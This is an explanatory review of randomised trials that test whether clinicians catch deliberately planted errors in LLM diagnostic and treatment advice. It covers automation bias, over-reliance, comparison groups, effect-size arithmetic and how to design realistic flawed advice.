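# Randomised trials of clinicians overseeing AI advice: planted errors, realistic cases and blinded scoring

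## What a trial of clinical oversight tests

Human oversight of medical AI means that a clinician reviews an AI system's advice and can accept, change or reject it before it affects a patient. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. Many other plans for medical AI also rely on doctors to notice when the system is wrong.

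A small group of randomised trials tests whether doctors notice errors in AI advice. The researchers give clinicians AI advice that contains a planted error, meaning a deliberate mistake, and score the clinicians' decisions. Advice is "flawed" if it contains a planted error and "sound" if it doesn't. In recent trials, the advice is a suggested diagnosis or treatment from a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that produces text.

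A clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning an AI recommendation without examining it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on doctors who work with AI.

### Why the system's own accuracy is not enough

Suppose an AI system names the right diagnosis in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts everything it suggests will be right 95 times. So will a doctor who corrects all five of its mistakes but, out of general suspicion, wrongly overrules five good suggestions. The first doctor provides no oversight and the second provides a good deal, but the system's accuracy and the doctors' final accuracy are the same for both. To tell them apart, one has to look separately at the five cases where the system was wrong and the 95 where it was right.

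A good model also does not reliably lead to good answers from the doctors who use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use the LLM GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% of the available marks, compared with 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for doctors who could not. Part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it may be because the researchers had refined the prompt for the solo runs, while the doctors had to write their own. The doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but as Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of these explanations.

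*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, with 92 doctors and five treatment cases, in which GPT-4 did raise the doctors' scores. The contrast means that how well doctors do with a model can't be inferred from how well the model does alone. It does not show that LLMs help with treatment but not with diagnosis, because the tasks and scoring also differed.

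The diagnostic trial also provides little evidence about whether doctors catch a model's mistakes. Goh and colleagues planted no errors, and the model made few of its own, earning 92% of the marks. The doctors scored lower than the model mostly because of useful help they didn't get from it.

High accuracy may even make clinicians worse at checking an AI's advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

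A study of oversight needs cases in which the AI is wrong, and waiting for them to occur naturally is slow. If a system errs in 5% of cases, a doctor who works through six cases has roughly a three-in-four chance of never seeing a wrong suggestion. Fifty such doctors would see about 15 wrong suggestions between them, scattered over different cases. Barone and colleagues' rate of over-reliance has as its denominator the occasions on which wrong advice reached a clinician, so it cannot be estimated if there are none.

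### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because it came from a machine. It can affect how clinicians read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity that software often interprets. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that the patient did not need.

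The printout may not have caused all of those mistakes, since some of the doctors might have misread the tracing unaided. Over-reliance is the plainer term for accepting wrong advice, whatever the reason, as when a doctor withdraws a drug the patient needs because the prescribing software has raised a false alarm. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors sharply, but that users also followed wrong alerts and missed errors the software had failed to flag.

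Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings about drug interactions also dismisses one that matters.

A trial can show that doctors over-rely on an AI system without showing that they defer to it *because* it is a machine, since people also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

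Barone and colleagues propose stricter definitions that track each decision from before the advice to after it. Over-reliance occurs when a clinician's first decision was acceptable, the LLM then recommended something inappropriate, and the clinician adopted it and ended with an unacceptable decision. Under-reliance occurs when the first decision was unacceptable, the LLM offered an applicable correction, and the clinician neither used it nor found another acceptable answer. If the clinician was already wrong and the LLM confirmed the mistake, the case counts as neither, and Barone and colleagues want researchers to record it separately. To use these definitions, a trial has to record the first decision before the advice appears. A trial that collects only one answer per case cannot classify individual decisions this way and has to compare groups of doctors instead.

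The idea of automation bias came from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching carefully for information themselves, and tested it on pilots flying simulated scenarios in computerised cockpits. They distinguished errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, from errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong instruction. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and were less likely to make errors, though this comparison was made after the fact and may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable.

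*Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment by Skitka that follows the same logic as the later medical trials. Eighty students, none taking part as pilots, performed a simplified flying task that required them to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never would. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

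Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67% correct responses, against 83.68% for students without it. On the six events that the aid missed, they did far worse, with 65% correct against 97%. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid improved performance on balance, and only its deliberate failures showed that the students using it had become less watchful.

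### How a trial runs

Medical trials apply the same logic to doctors. The trial by Goh and colleagues followed a typical sequence of steps, although it had no planted errors.

The researchers first recruit clinicians. Goh and colleagues recruited 50 through email lists at three American academic medical centres and paid them to take part. Of these clinicians, 26 were fully qualified and 24 were still in specialist training.

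Next the researchers randomise the participants. Chance decides who joins which group, so any difference between the groups at the start is due to luck. One group, the control group, is the standard of comparison. It worked without an LLM in Goh and colleagues' trial, but in a trial of oversight it may receive AI advice that the researchers have left unaltered.

Then the doctors work through vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. Goh and colleagues used six, based on actual patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. Each doctor had an hour and saw the cases in random order. The doctors in the LLM group chatted with GPT-4 themselves, so each may have read different advice. Researchers who want to plant errors usually need to set the AI's recommendation beforehand. Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 Pakistani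 trial (the Qazi error trial), which Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered as *Trust or Verify?*.

The doctors answer in writing. Goh and colleagues asked for a structured reflection, in which doctors give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. This shows more than a diagnosis alone, since a doctor can name the right disease for bad reasons, or name the wrong one but order the test that would reveal the error.

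Graders who do not know which group an answer came from then mark the answers. A trial is single-blind when only the participants, or only the people who assess them, do not know who is in which group. In Goh and colleagues' trial, only the graders could be blinded, because the doctors knew whether they had a chatbot.

Finally, the researchers compare the groups. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 74% to 76% is 2 percentage points, but a 2.7% increase relative to 74%. The researchers also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

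Here the interval ran from −4 to 8. The data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a fairly useful benefit, so they do not prove that GPT-4 makes no difference. In the trial of treatment decisions that Barone and colleagues describe, the gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. That whole interval lies above zero, so the trial counts as evidence of a benefit on its cases.

### Control, realism and a clean score

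Designers of oversight trials want to control the errors in the AI advice, keep the task realistic and score the answers objectively, but these aims conflict.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and needs an urgent scan. The AI diagnoses a heart attack and recommends blood-thinning drugs, which could make any bleeding worse. The supervising doctor should question this advice, because a heart attack does not readily explain the difference in blood pressure between the arms.

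Researchers who write a wrong diagnosis into the advice themselves know exactly where the mistake is and can show it in the same words to every doctor in the group. They can't control the AI's natural errors in this way. Those errors also tend to cluster in hard cases, where doctors would have gone wrong without any advice, so a wrong answer after wrong advice is weak evidence that the advice misled the doctor.

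Researchers who plant errors in the advice also choose how often it fails. Sánchez makes this criticism of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings among very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez takes the result as proof that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how much damage it does in routine screening. That seems right. The high error rate could also distort the result in either direction, because doctors who meet many errors may grow suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work.

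Planting errors also means moving the trial out of real patient care. Researchers cannot ethically introduce a false diagnosis into the care of a real patient with a torn aorta, so they use a written vignette, which changes the clinician's task. The vignette gives the blood pressure in both arms, whereas in the emergency department someone has to think of measuring both. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that vignettes prepared by clinicians leave out interviewing patients and gathering data.

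A vignette can make an error easier to catch because it supplies the clue, or harder to catch because the doctor cannot go back to the patient or ask a colleague. A doctor working through vignettes in a quiet hour at a computer is also free of the pressures under which oversight is most likely to fail. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which describes a hypothetical junior doctor using AI advice on a patient with chest pain, lists high workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Researchers use the term ecological validity for how closely a study's tasks, information, pressures and stakes match those of real practice.

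Scoring is also difficult. The most objective rule would give one mark for "aortic dissection" and none for anything else. It would fail a doctor who writes "heart attack" but withholds the blood thinners and orders a scan of the aorta because the arm pressures worry her, even though in practice she would probably have caught the error. A rubric, a written marking scheme agreed by experts, can give her credit for the scan, but graders then have to judge which next steps deserve credit and how much. A broad rubric can also be too lenient. Under the scheme of Goh and colleagues, sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis still earned marks, so a doctor who fully accepted the planted diagnosis of heart attack could get a respectable score.

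Researchers who want a clean score also have good reason to plant gross errors, such as a diagnosis of heart attack when the man has a dissection, because graders will agree that these are wrong. If the AI had instead named the dissection but set his blood pressure target a little too high, experts might disagree about whether the advice was wrong, and a doctor who let it pass might have made a defensible choice. However, gross errors may also be the easiest for doctors to catch.

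## What flawed AI advice is compared with

If doctors score 73% with AI advice that contains planted errors, the errors may have misled them, or the cases may have been hard. Researchers need a second score to tell these explanations apart. It can come from doctors given sound advice, doctors given no advice, the same doctors before they saw the advice, or doctors given the same wrong advice by a human colleague.

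The choice of comparison determines the trial's estimand, which is the exact quantity the trial is designed to estimate, including who the researchers compare with whom and under what exposure. If two studies use different comparisons, a 14-percentage-point drop in performance from wrong advice can mean quite different things in each.

### The Qazi error trial

The Qazi error trial compared flawed advice with sound advice. Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and reported it in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

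The 44 participants were registered doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can and can't do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so they should have been better prepared than most doctors to catch a mistake.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to each group. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over a video call, and could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The control group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by a trained doctor, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration.

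Three blinded graders marked the answers against a rubric. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). For the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval, 10.0 to 26.6).

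The averages differ by 11.6 and 14.4 points, and the adjusted differences are larger. The adjusted differences come from a statistical model that allows for other sources of variation, such as some cases being harder than others.

The two results are not independent, because the first-choice diagnosis also counts towards the main score, possibly heavily. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces the trial's registration, lists 18 points for the most accurate first choice and 1 point for each plausible diagnosis or correct finding, whereas the plan in *Trust or Verify?* gave the first choice only 2 points. If the graders used the heavier weighting, much of the 14-point gap comes from doctors choosing the wrong disease, and less from poorer reasoning along the way.

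One strength of this comparison is that both groups worked through the same vignettes with the same model's advice, so case difficulty cannot explain the gap in their results. Apart from chance differences between the groups, only the planted errors can explain it.

### From six cases to the flawed ones

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors had an effect only in the cases that contained them, the difference in those cases must have been larger than 14 points.

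Because half the cases had flawed advice, the overall difference is the average of two differences:

overall difference = ½ × (difference on the flawed cases) + ½ × (difference on the other cases)

If the groups did equally well on the other cases, the difference on the flawed cases is −14 ÷ 0.5, or −28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a short summary of the trial for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only doctors who read them, the 28-point drop is an average of a larger drop among that 70% and no drop among the other 30%. The drop among readers would then be 28 ÷ 0.7, or about 40 points.

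| Difference between flawed and sound advice | Estimate | 95% interval, scaled in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| All six cases | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| The three flawed cases | −28.0 points | −39.4 to −16.6 |
| Flawed cases in which the doctor read the advice | −40.0 points | −56.3 to −23.7 |

Only the top row is a result of the trial. The other two rows rest on assumptions, and their true uncertainty is wider than the scaled intervals.

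One assumption behind the calculated 28-point drop on flawed cases is that the flawed advice did not change how doctors handled their other cases. But a doctor who catches a blatant error in her second case may ignore good advice in her third. If such suspicion lowered the flawed-advice group's score on sound cases by 4 points, the drop on flawed cases would be 24 points. If the errors instead made doctors more careful and raised their score on sound cases by 4 points, the drop would be 32. Comparing the two groups directly on the three altered cases would avoid this assumption and provide better evidence than the calculation.

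The step from 28 to 40 is less reliable, because NEJM Clinician gives the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT, while the calculation needs the share of cases in which they did. A doctor who opened the advice for two of six cases may count as having consulted ChatGPT, even if she read none of the three errors. If doctors read the advice in only half of the flawed cases, the drop per reading would be 56 points.

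The 40-point figure also describes doctors who chose to read the advice. They may have read it because they were unsure, and unsure doctors are probably easier to mislead. The figure therefore does not apply to software that shows its advice whether or not the doctor wants it.

For most purposes the middle row is the most useful. The overall difference of 14 points depends on the researchers' decision to alter half of the cases. If they had altered one case in six and the doctors had reacted in the same way, the difference would have been under 5 points, even though the doctors' oversight was just as weak.

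The rough size of the drop is also consistent with doctors catching many of the errors. On the plain averages, and assuming both groups scored 84.9% on the sound cases, doctors in the flawed-advice group still earned about 62% of the marks on the flawed ones. They can't have copied all the errors, although some of those marks went to doctors who had not read the advice, and some may have gone to doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis but reasoned well about it.

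### Lost help and added harm

A doctor who sees wrong advice misses out on right advice. The gap between sound and flawed advice therefore has two parts:

sound − flawed = (sound − no advice) + (no advice − flawed)

The first bracketed term is lost help, the improvement that good advice would have brought. The second is added harm, the amount by which wrong advice lowers doctors' performance below what they would have achieved on their own.

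Suppose an AI system diagnoses a heart attack in the man with the torn aorta. One doctor would have missed the tear without the AI, and she still misses it. She has lost the help of a correct suggestion, but the wrong one has not made her diagnosis worse. Another doctor would have found the tear on his own, but he accepts the AI's diagnosis instead. The wrong advice has done added harm only in the second case. Barone and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of over-reliance.

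A trial that compares only sound advice with flawed advice measures the total gap in doctors' scores, but not how much of it is help lost and how much is harm added. Suppose doctors score 85% with sound advice and 57% with flawed advice, a gap of 28 points. The whole gap is lost help if they would have scored 57% unaided, and added harm if they would have scored 85%. If they would have scored 45% unaided, the flawed advice improved their answers, which can happen because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis at the top may still list useful findings or name a test that reveals the right diagnosis. The Qazi error trial would show the same results in all three cases.

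Adding a third group that receives no advice separates the harm of flawed advice from the benefit of correct advice. EndoAI (2026) reports an experiment with three such groups of students, who had finished their foundation courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. They saw either no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations matched the correct ones in length and format and often combined true premises with a false conclusion.

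Students given no explanation were right 21% of the time. Correct explanations raised this to 23%, and misleading ones lowered it to 9%. The 14-point gap between correct and misleading explanations is the same size as the main difference in the Qazi error trial. Here, 2 of those points come from the benefit of correct explanations and 12 from the harm of misleading ones. Both groups given explanations were also more confident than the students given none.

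The two brackets matter to anyone who is deciding whether to introduce an AI system at all. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong. Compared with having no system, doctors gain (sound − no advice) in the other cases and lose (no advice − flawed) in these. Gains and losses balance when

*e* = (sound − no advice) ÷ (sound − flawed)

With the students' scores, this gives 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. If more than one explanation in seven were misleading, the students would do better without explanations. This figure is only rough, since a 2-point gain is small enough to be noise and people may react differently when errors are rarer. But a trial without a no-advice group cannot provide even a rough estimate, because the numerator is the gain over that group.

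### Doctors without any advice

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the team behind the Qazi error trial. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and recruited 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan who had trained in AI, of whom 58 finished. One group could use an LLM as well as conventional resources, and the other had only conventional resources. Both had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

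Doctors with the LLM averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they did not make full use of it.

This gain is far larger than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found in the United States. Part of the reason may be that the American doctors scored 74% without an LLM and had less to gain. Training may also have contributed, and the Pakistani researchers conclude that their result shows a critical need for AI education. Their trial can't establish this, because it measured the effect of LLM access among doctors who had all taken the training, with no untrained group for comparison.

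The difference between 2 and 27.5 points means that doctors given flawed advice instead of sound advice can lose almost no help or a great deal, depending on how well they do unaided. If they struggle with the cases on their own, we would expect them to do much better with sound advice than with flawed advice, even if the flawed advice made nobody's judgment worse.

The Qazi error trial lacks a no-advice score. If the 42.6% were used in its place, flawed advice would appear better than none, and the planted errors would appear to have done no added harm, because doctors in the flawed-advice group scored roughly 62% on the flawed cases by the calculation above.

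That conclusion would be unsafe because the two trials had different doctors, and the researchers may have changed the cases or the weighting of the marks between them. Doctors in the earlier trial also used the LLM itself, while those in the error trial received finished recommendations. Doctors with sound advice in the error trial scored 84.9%, over 13 points more than doctors with an LLM in the earlier one. Something other than the planted errors clearly caused this gap, and it could also have made unaided doctors score differently in the two trials.

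Borrowing a comparison group from another trial works better when both trials use the same cases and scoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues with a new set of American doctors. Those working with conventional resources had a mean score of 75%, close to the median of 74% in the earlier trial. This agreement makes it reasonable to compare the two trials, although the comparison is still weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

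A study of working clinicians points to added harm from flawed AI advice. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 doctors and nurses judged images for wound maceration, a softening of the skin around a wound caused by too much moisture. In this simulated task, the AI recommendations could be correct or incorrect. Each participant made six decisions, for a total of 1,338. According to a research summary of the paper, the AI influenced accuracy more strongly than clinician factors, including experience and qualifications.

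*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. This drop, measured in practising professionals, is the second bracket of the equation. The task was narrower than diagnosing from a full case history, so the effect may differ in size for LLM advice on a complicated patient.

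Liu and colleagues also write that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten. That could be literally true only if fewer than one decision in ten was right without help, so the figure is more likely to be a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Clinicians who are right half the time have odds of 1, and raising those odds tenfold, to 10 to 1, would make them right about 91% of the time. That would be a large benefit, but accuracy would have less than doubled.

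### The clinician's own earlier answer

Researchers can also ask each clinician to answer each case before and after seeing the advice. The first answer is the no-advice baseline for that clinician on that case. Barone and colleagues' definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance require this baseline, and comparing the two answers can reveal changes that are not visible in an average.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, used this method with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, then gained access to an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, which leaves 94 with no change.

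The chatbot appeared to help on average, but the paired answers show that accuracy fell for two students for every five who improved. A comparison of group averages would have largely missed this. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings support this only in part, because a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed her ranking without claiming that the change was an improvement.

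The larger weakness is that no group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI. Some students would have changed their rankings on a second look anyway, for better or worse. The benefit was greatest among students who had done worst at first, but chance alone can produce this pattern, because a student whose first score was low partly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time even without a chatbot.

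When doctors diagnose the same cases without and then with AI advice, part of any improvement may also come from already knowing where each case's difficulties lie. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases without and then with help from an LLM, completing both rounds on the same day. The researchers chose a single day to stop the doctors from looking up the answers between rounds. They list the lack of a washout period, a gap long enough for memories of the cases to fade, among the study's limitations.

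Everett and colleagues randomised doctors to see GPT-4's assessment of each case either before or after giving their own. Of the 70 doctors in the analysis, 27 saw the AI's assessment first. The other 43 answered first with conventional resources, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. GPT-4 had custom instructions to set its assessment beside the doctor's, point out agreements and disagreements, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctors could then discuss the case with the system.

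The baseline for both groups was 75%, the average score of those 43 doctors on their first answers. After consulting the AI, the same doctors scored 82%, a gain of 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6). The doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, 9.9 points above the baseline (interval 4.7 to 15). The interval is narrower for the doctors who answered twice, as one would expect, because differences in ability between doctors don't affect that comparison.

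Their paired answers also showed some harm. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, scores rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, 11 of them by a single point. The 12 falls may reflect over-reliance, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because the researchers planted no errors and a doctor can abandon a good answer after misreading sound advice. Confirming it would require checking what the AI had recommended in each of the 12 cases.

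Doctors who saw the AI's assessment before giving their own scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16). The difference in overall score was only 3.0 points, and its interval included zero. Everett and colleagues suggest that AI output is more persuasive when it arrives before the doctor has finished thinking. Being persuaded usually helps when the model averages 87% on its own. The same persuasiveness would presumably do more damage when the advice is wrong, but the trial had no planted errors, so it couldn't measure how much.

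Asking doctors for a first answer can also change the AI's advice. Doctors who answered first were supposed to paste their answers into the system. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first and 3% of those where the AI had. A live chatbot may therefore repeat doctors' own opinions back to them. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the recommendations in advance, as Qazi and colleagues did, while still collecting a first answer from each doctor.

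Another way to use clinicians as their own controls is to give each of them correct advice on some cases and incorrect advice on others. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez criticises for its high error rate. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with incorrect ones, and moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Sánchez considers the comparison within each reader a strength, and it rules out the possibility that one group had better radiologists. But it still compares correct with incorrect advice, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave them, and they may have needed a lot of help.

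### The same advice from a human colleague

The Qazi preprint concludes that the wrong recommendations lowered performance by causing automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague misleads doctors too. If a senior doctor had told the participants that the patient was having a heart attack, many might have believed it.

The planted errors did lower the scores, and the objection is only to the explanation. Both groups in the Qazi error trial got their advice from AI, so the trial could have produced the same result even if doctors treated ChatGPT exactly as they would treat a colleague.

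Other research gives the objection some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. The order in which they saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect how readily they accepted the next one. A suggestion may lead doctors to look for findings that fit it, whether or not it comes from a computer.

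The control group that would settle the matter is one that receives the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. A complete test would have four groups, with sound and flawed advice each attributed to an AI system or to a person. The effect of the machine is then

(sound − flawed, from the AI) − (sound − flawed, from the colleague)

If flawed advice lowers scores by 28 points whether it is attributed to an AI or a colleague, automation bias explains none of the loss. If it lowers scores by 28 points when attributed to an AI and 18 when attributed to a colleague, automation bias accounts for 10 points, and the other 18 are the effect of receiving a bad suggestion from either source.

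The two groups given sound advice let researchers distinguish between blind deference and a failure to tell sound advice from flawed. If doctors follow the AI more than they follow a colleague, whatever it recommends, they will do worse than the group advised by a colleague when the advice is wrong and better when it is right. Researchers who looked only at flawed advice would see the harm from this greater trust and miss the benefit.

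Existing studies cover parts of this design. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave identical wrong advice under both labels, which covers the groups with flawed advice. The result favours the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* provides evidence on the groups given sound advice. Physicians received only correct diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist, and some of it came with a mark on the image. They rated the AI's advice as better than the radiologist's, and they were most accurate when they had marked advice from the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the marks showed the area the prediction was based on and improved accuracy. An AI label evidently does not put doctors off good advice.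 Since none of the advice was wrong, the study can't show whether the label also makes them less critical of bad advice.

A randomised study from October 2026 gave internal medicine faculty members consultation advice, the kind of opinion that a hospital doctor requests from a specialist, and varied its apparent source. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists and adopted the recommendations at almost the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human, according to the news article *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026).

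This result is what we would expect if doctors judged advice by its content rather than its source, and it is evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice. For example, doctors could adopt 80% of recommendations under both labels while accepting every wrong one labelled as AI and rejecting every wrong one labelled as a specialist's, if they also accepted fewer of the correct recommendations labelled as AI. This seems unlikely, but only separate adoption rates for correct and wrong recommendations can rule it out.

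The best remedy depends on why doctors follow flawed advice. If they defer to machines in particular, reminding them that the machine is fallible may help. If they are susceptible to any confident suggestion, they need a habit of checking advice from colleagues as well. The same Pakistani team has since tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Qazi nudge trial, in which both groups saw flawed advice. A benefit from such a display would not show which explanation is right, because a prompt to check could help doctors respond better to bad advice from anyone.

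Experiments that change only whether advice is labelled as coming from an LLM or a colleague hold everything else constant, including the wording and the error. Even if doctors responded identically to both labels, that would not mean an LLM was as safe as a colleague. In a hospital, a doctor who doubts a specialist's opinion can phone the specialist to ask whether she noticed the difference in blood pressure between the arms, and may learn that nobody had told her about it.

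## Planting errors in the AI's advice

Researchers who plant errors choose what the AI gets wrong, how hard the mistake is to spot and how often it occurs, and each choice affects how many doctors catch it. If Qazi and colleagues had planted more obvious errors, the same doctors would probably have lost fewer than 14 points, so the size of the loss depends on the errors as well as the doctors.

### From a case to a planted error

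The researchers start with a case that has a right answer that experts agree on, and enough information for a doctor to reach it. Such cases take work to assemble. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians picked 149 promising cases. A case entered the final set of 100 only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations. Even so, 61% of the cases needed small changes, such as adding a missing detail or another acceptable test.

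In a trial of oversight, most participants should be able to solve the case without help. If they can't, a wrong answer after flawed advice mostly reflects the lack of correct advice rather than a failure of oversight. The case also needs a clue that conflicts with the planted error, since otherwise even a careful doctor would have no reason to object.

Next the researchers choose the kind of error. In the invented case of the man with the torn aorta, sound advice would name aortic dissection, point out the difference in blood pressure between his arms, warn against blood thinners and recommend an urgent scan. Researchers could plant the error in any of these parts.

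| Kind of error | Change to the advice | How a doctor could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | "Heart attack" replaces "aortic dissection" | Ask why the pressure differs between the arms |
| False supporting fact | The advice gives the pressure as equal in both arms | Reread the case |
| Unsafe treatment | The advice names the dissection but recommends blood thinners | Know that blood thinners are dangerous with a torn aorta |
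| Omission | The advice names the dissection but leaves out the urgent scan | Notice that the scan is missing |

A false supporting fact can do damage even when the conclusion is right. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* contains a naturally occurring example, from an AI summary of a simulated patient record. According to the summary, a clinician had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes was getting worse. In the record, the clinician had increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A doctor who read only the summary would know the correct treatment but would wrongly believe that the diabetes was known to be getting worse.

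The wrong suggestion should also be specific enough to recognise in a doctor's answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, doctors in specialist training saw a numerical risk estimate and an "AI interpretation". The interpretation was wrong in some cases. The researchers counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong category or its wrong recommendation for managing the patient. This rule is easy to apply, but without unaided readings of the same images, it also counts mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

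The error then has to read like the model's usual fluent prose, because a clumsy sentence or a missing section could make doctors suspicious. One way to do this is to have the model write the error. The plan for the Qazi error trial in *Trust or Verify?* was for the LLM to produce the flawed diagnostic information for three cases. Wu and colleagues also asked eight LLMs for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on every case, which gave them a large stock of plausible bad advice.

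The rest of the advice has to fit the planted error. If the advice gives "heart attack" as the diagnosis but its reasoning still discusses a torn aorta, clinicians can spot the error from the contradiction alone. If the researchers rewrite everything, the flawed version may be longer or more confident than the sound one, and the trial will then also measure the effect of length or confidence. A sensible compromise is to keep the length, layout and tone the same and change only the sentences needed to support the error.

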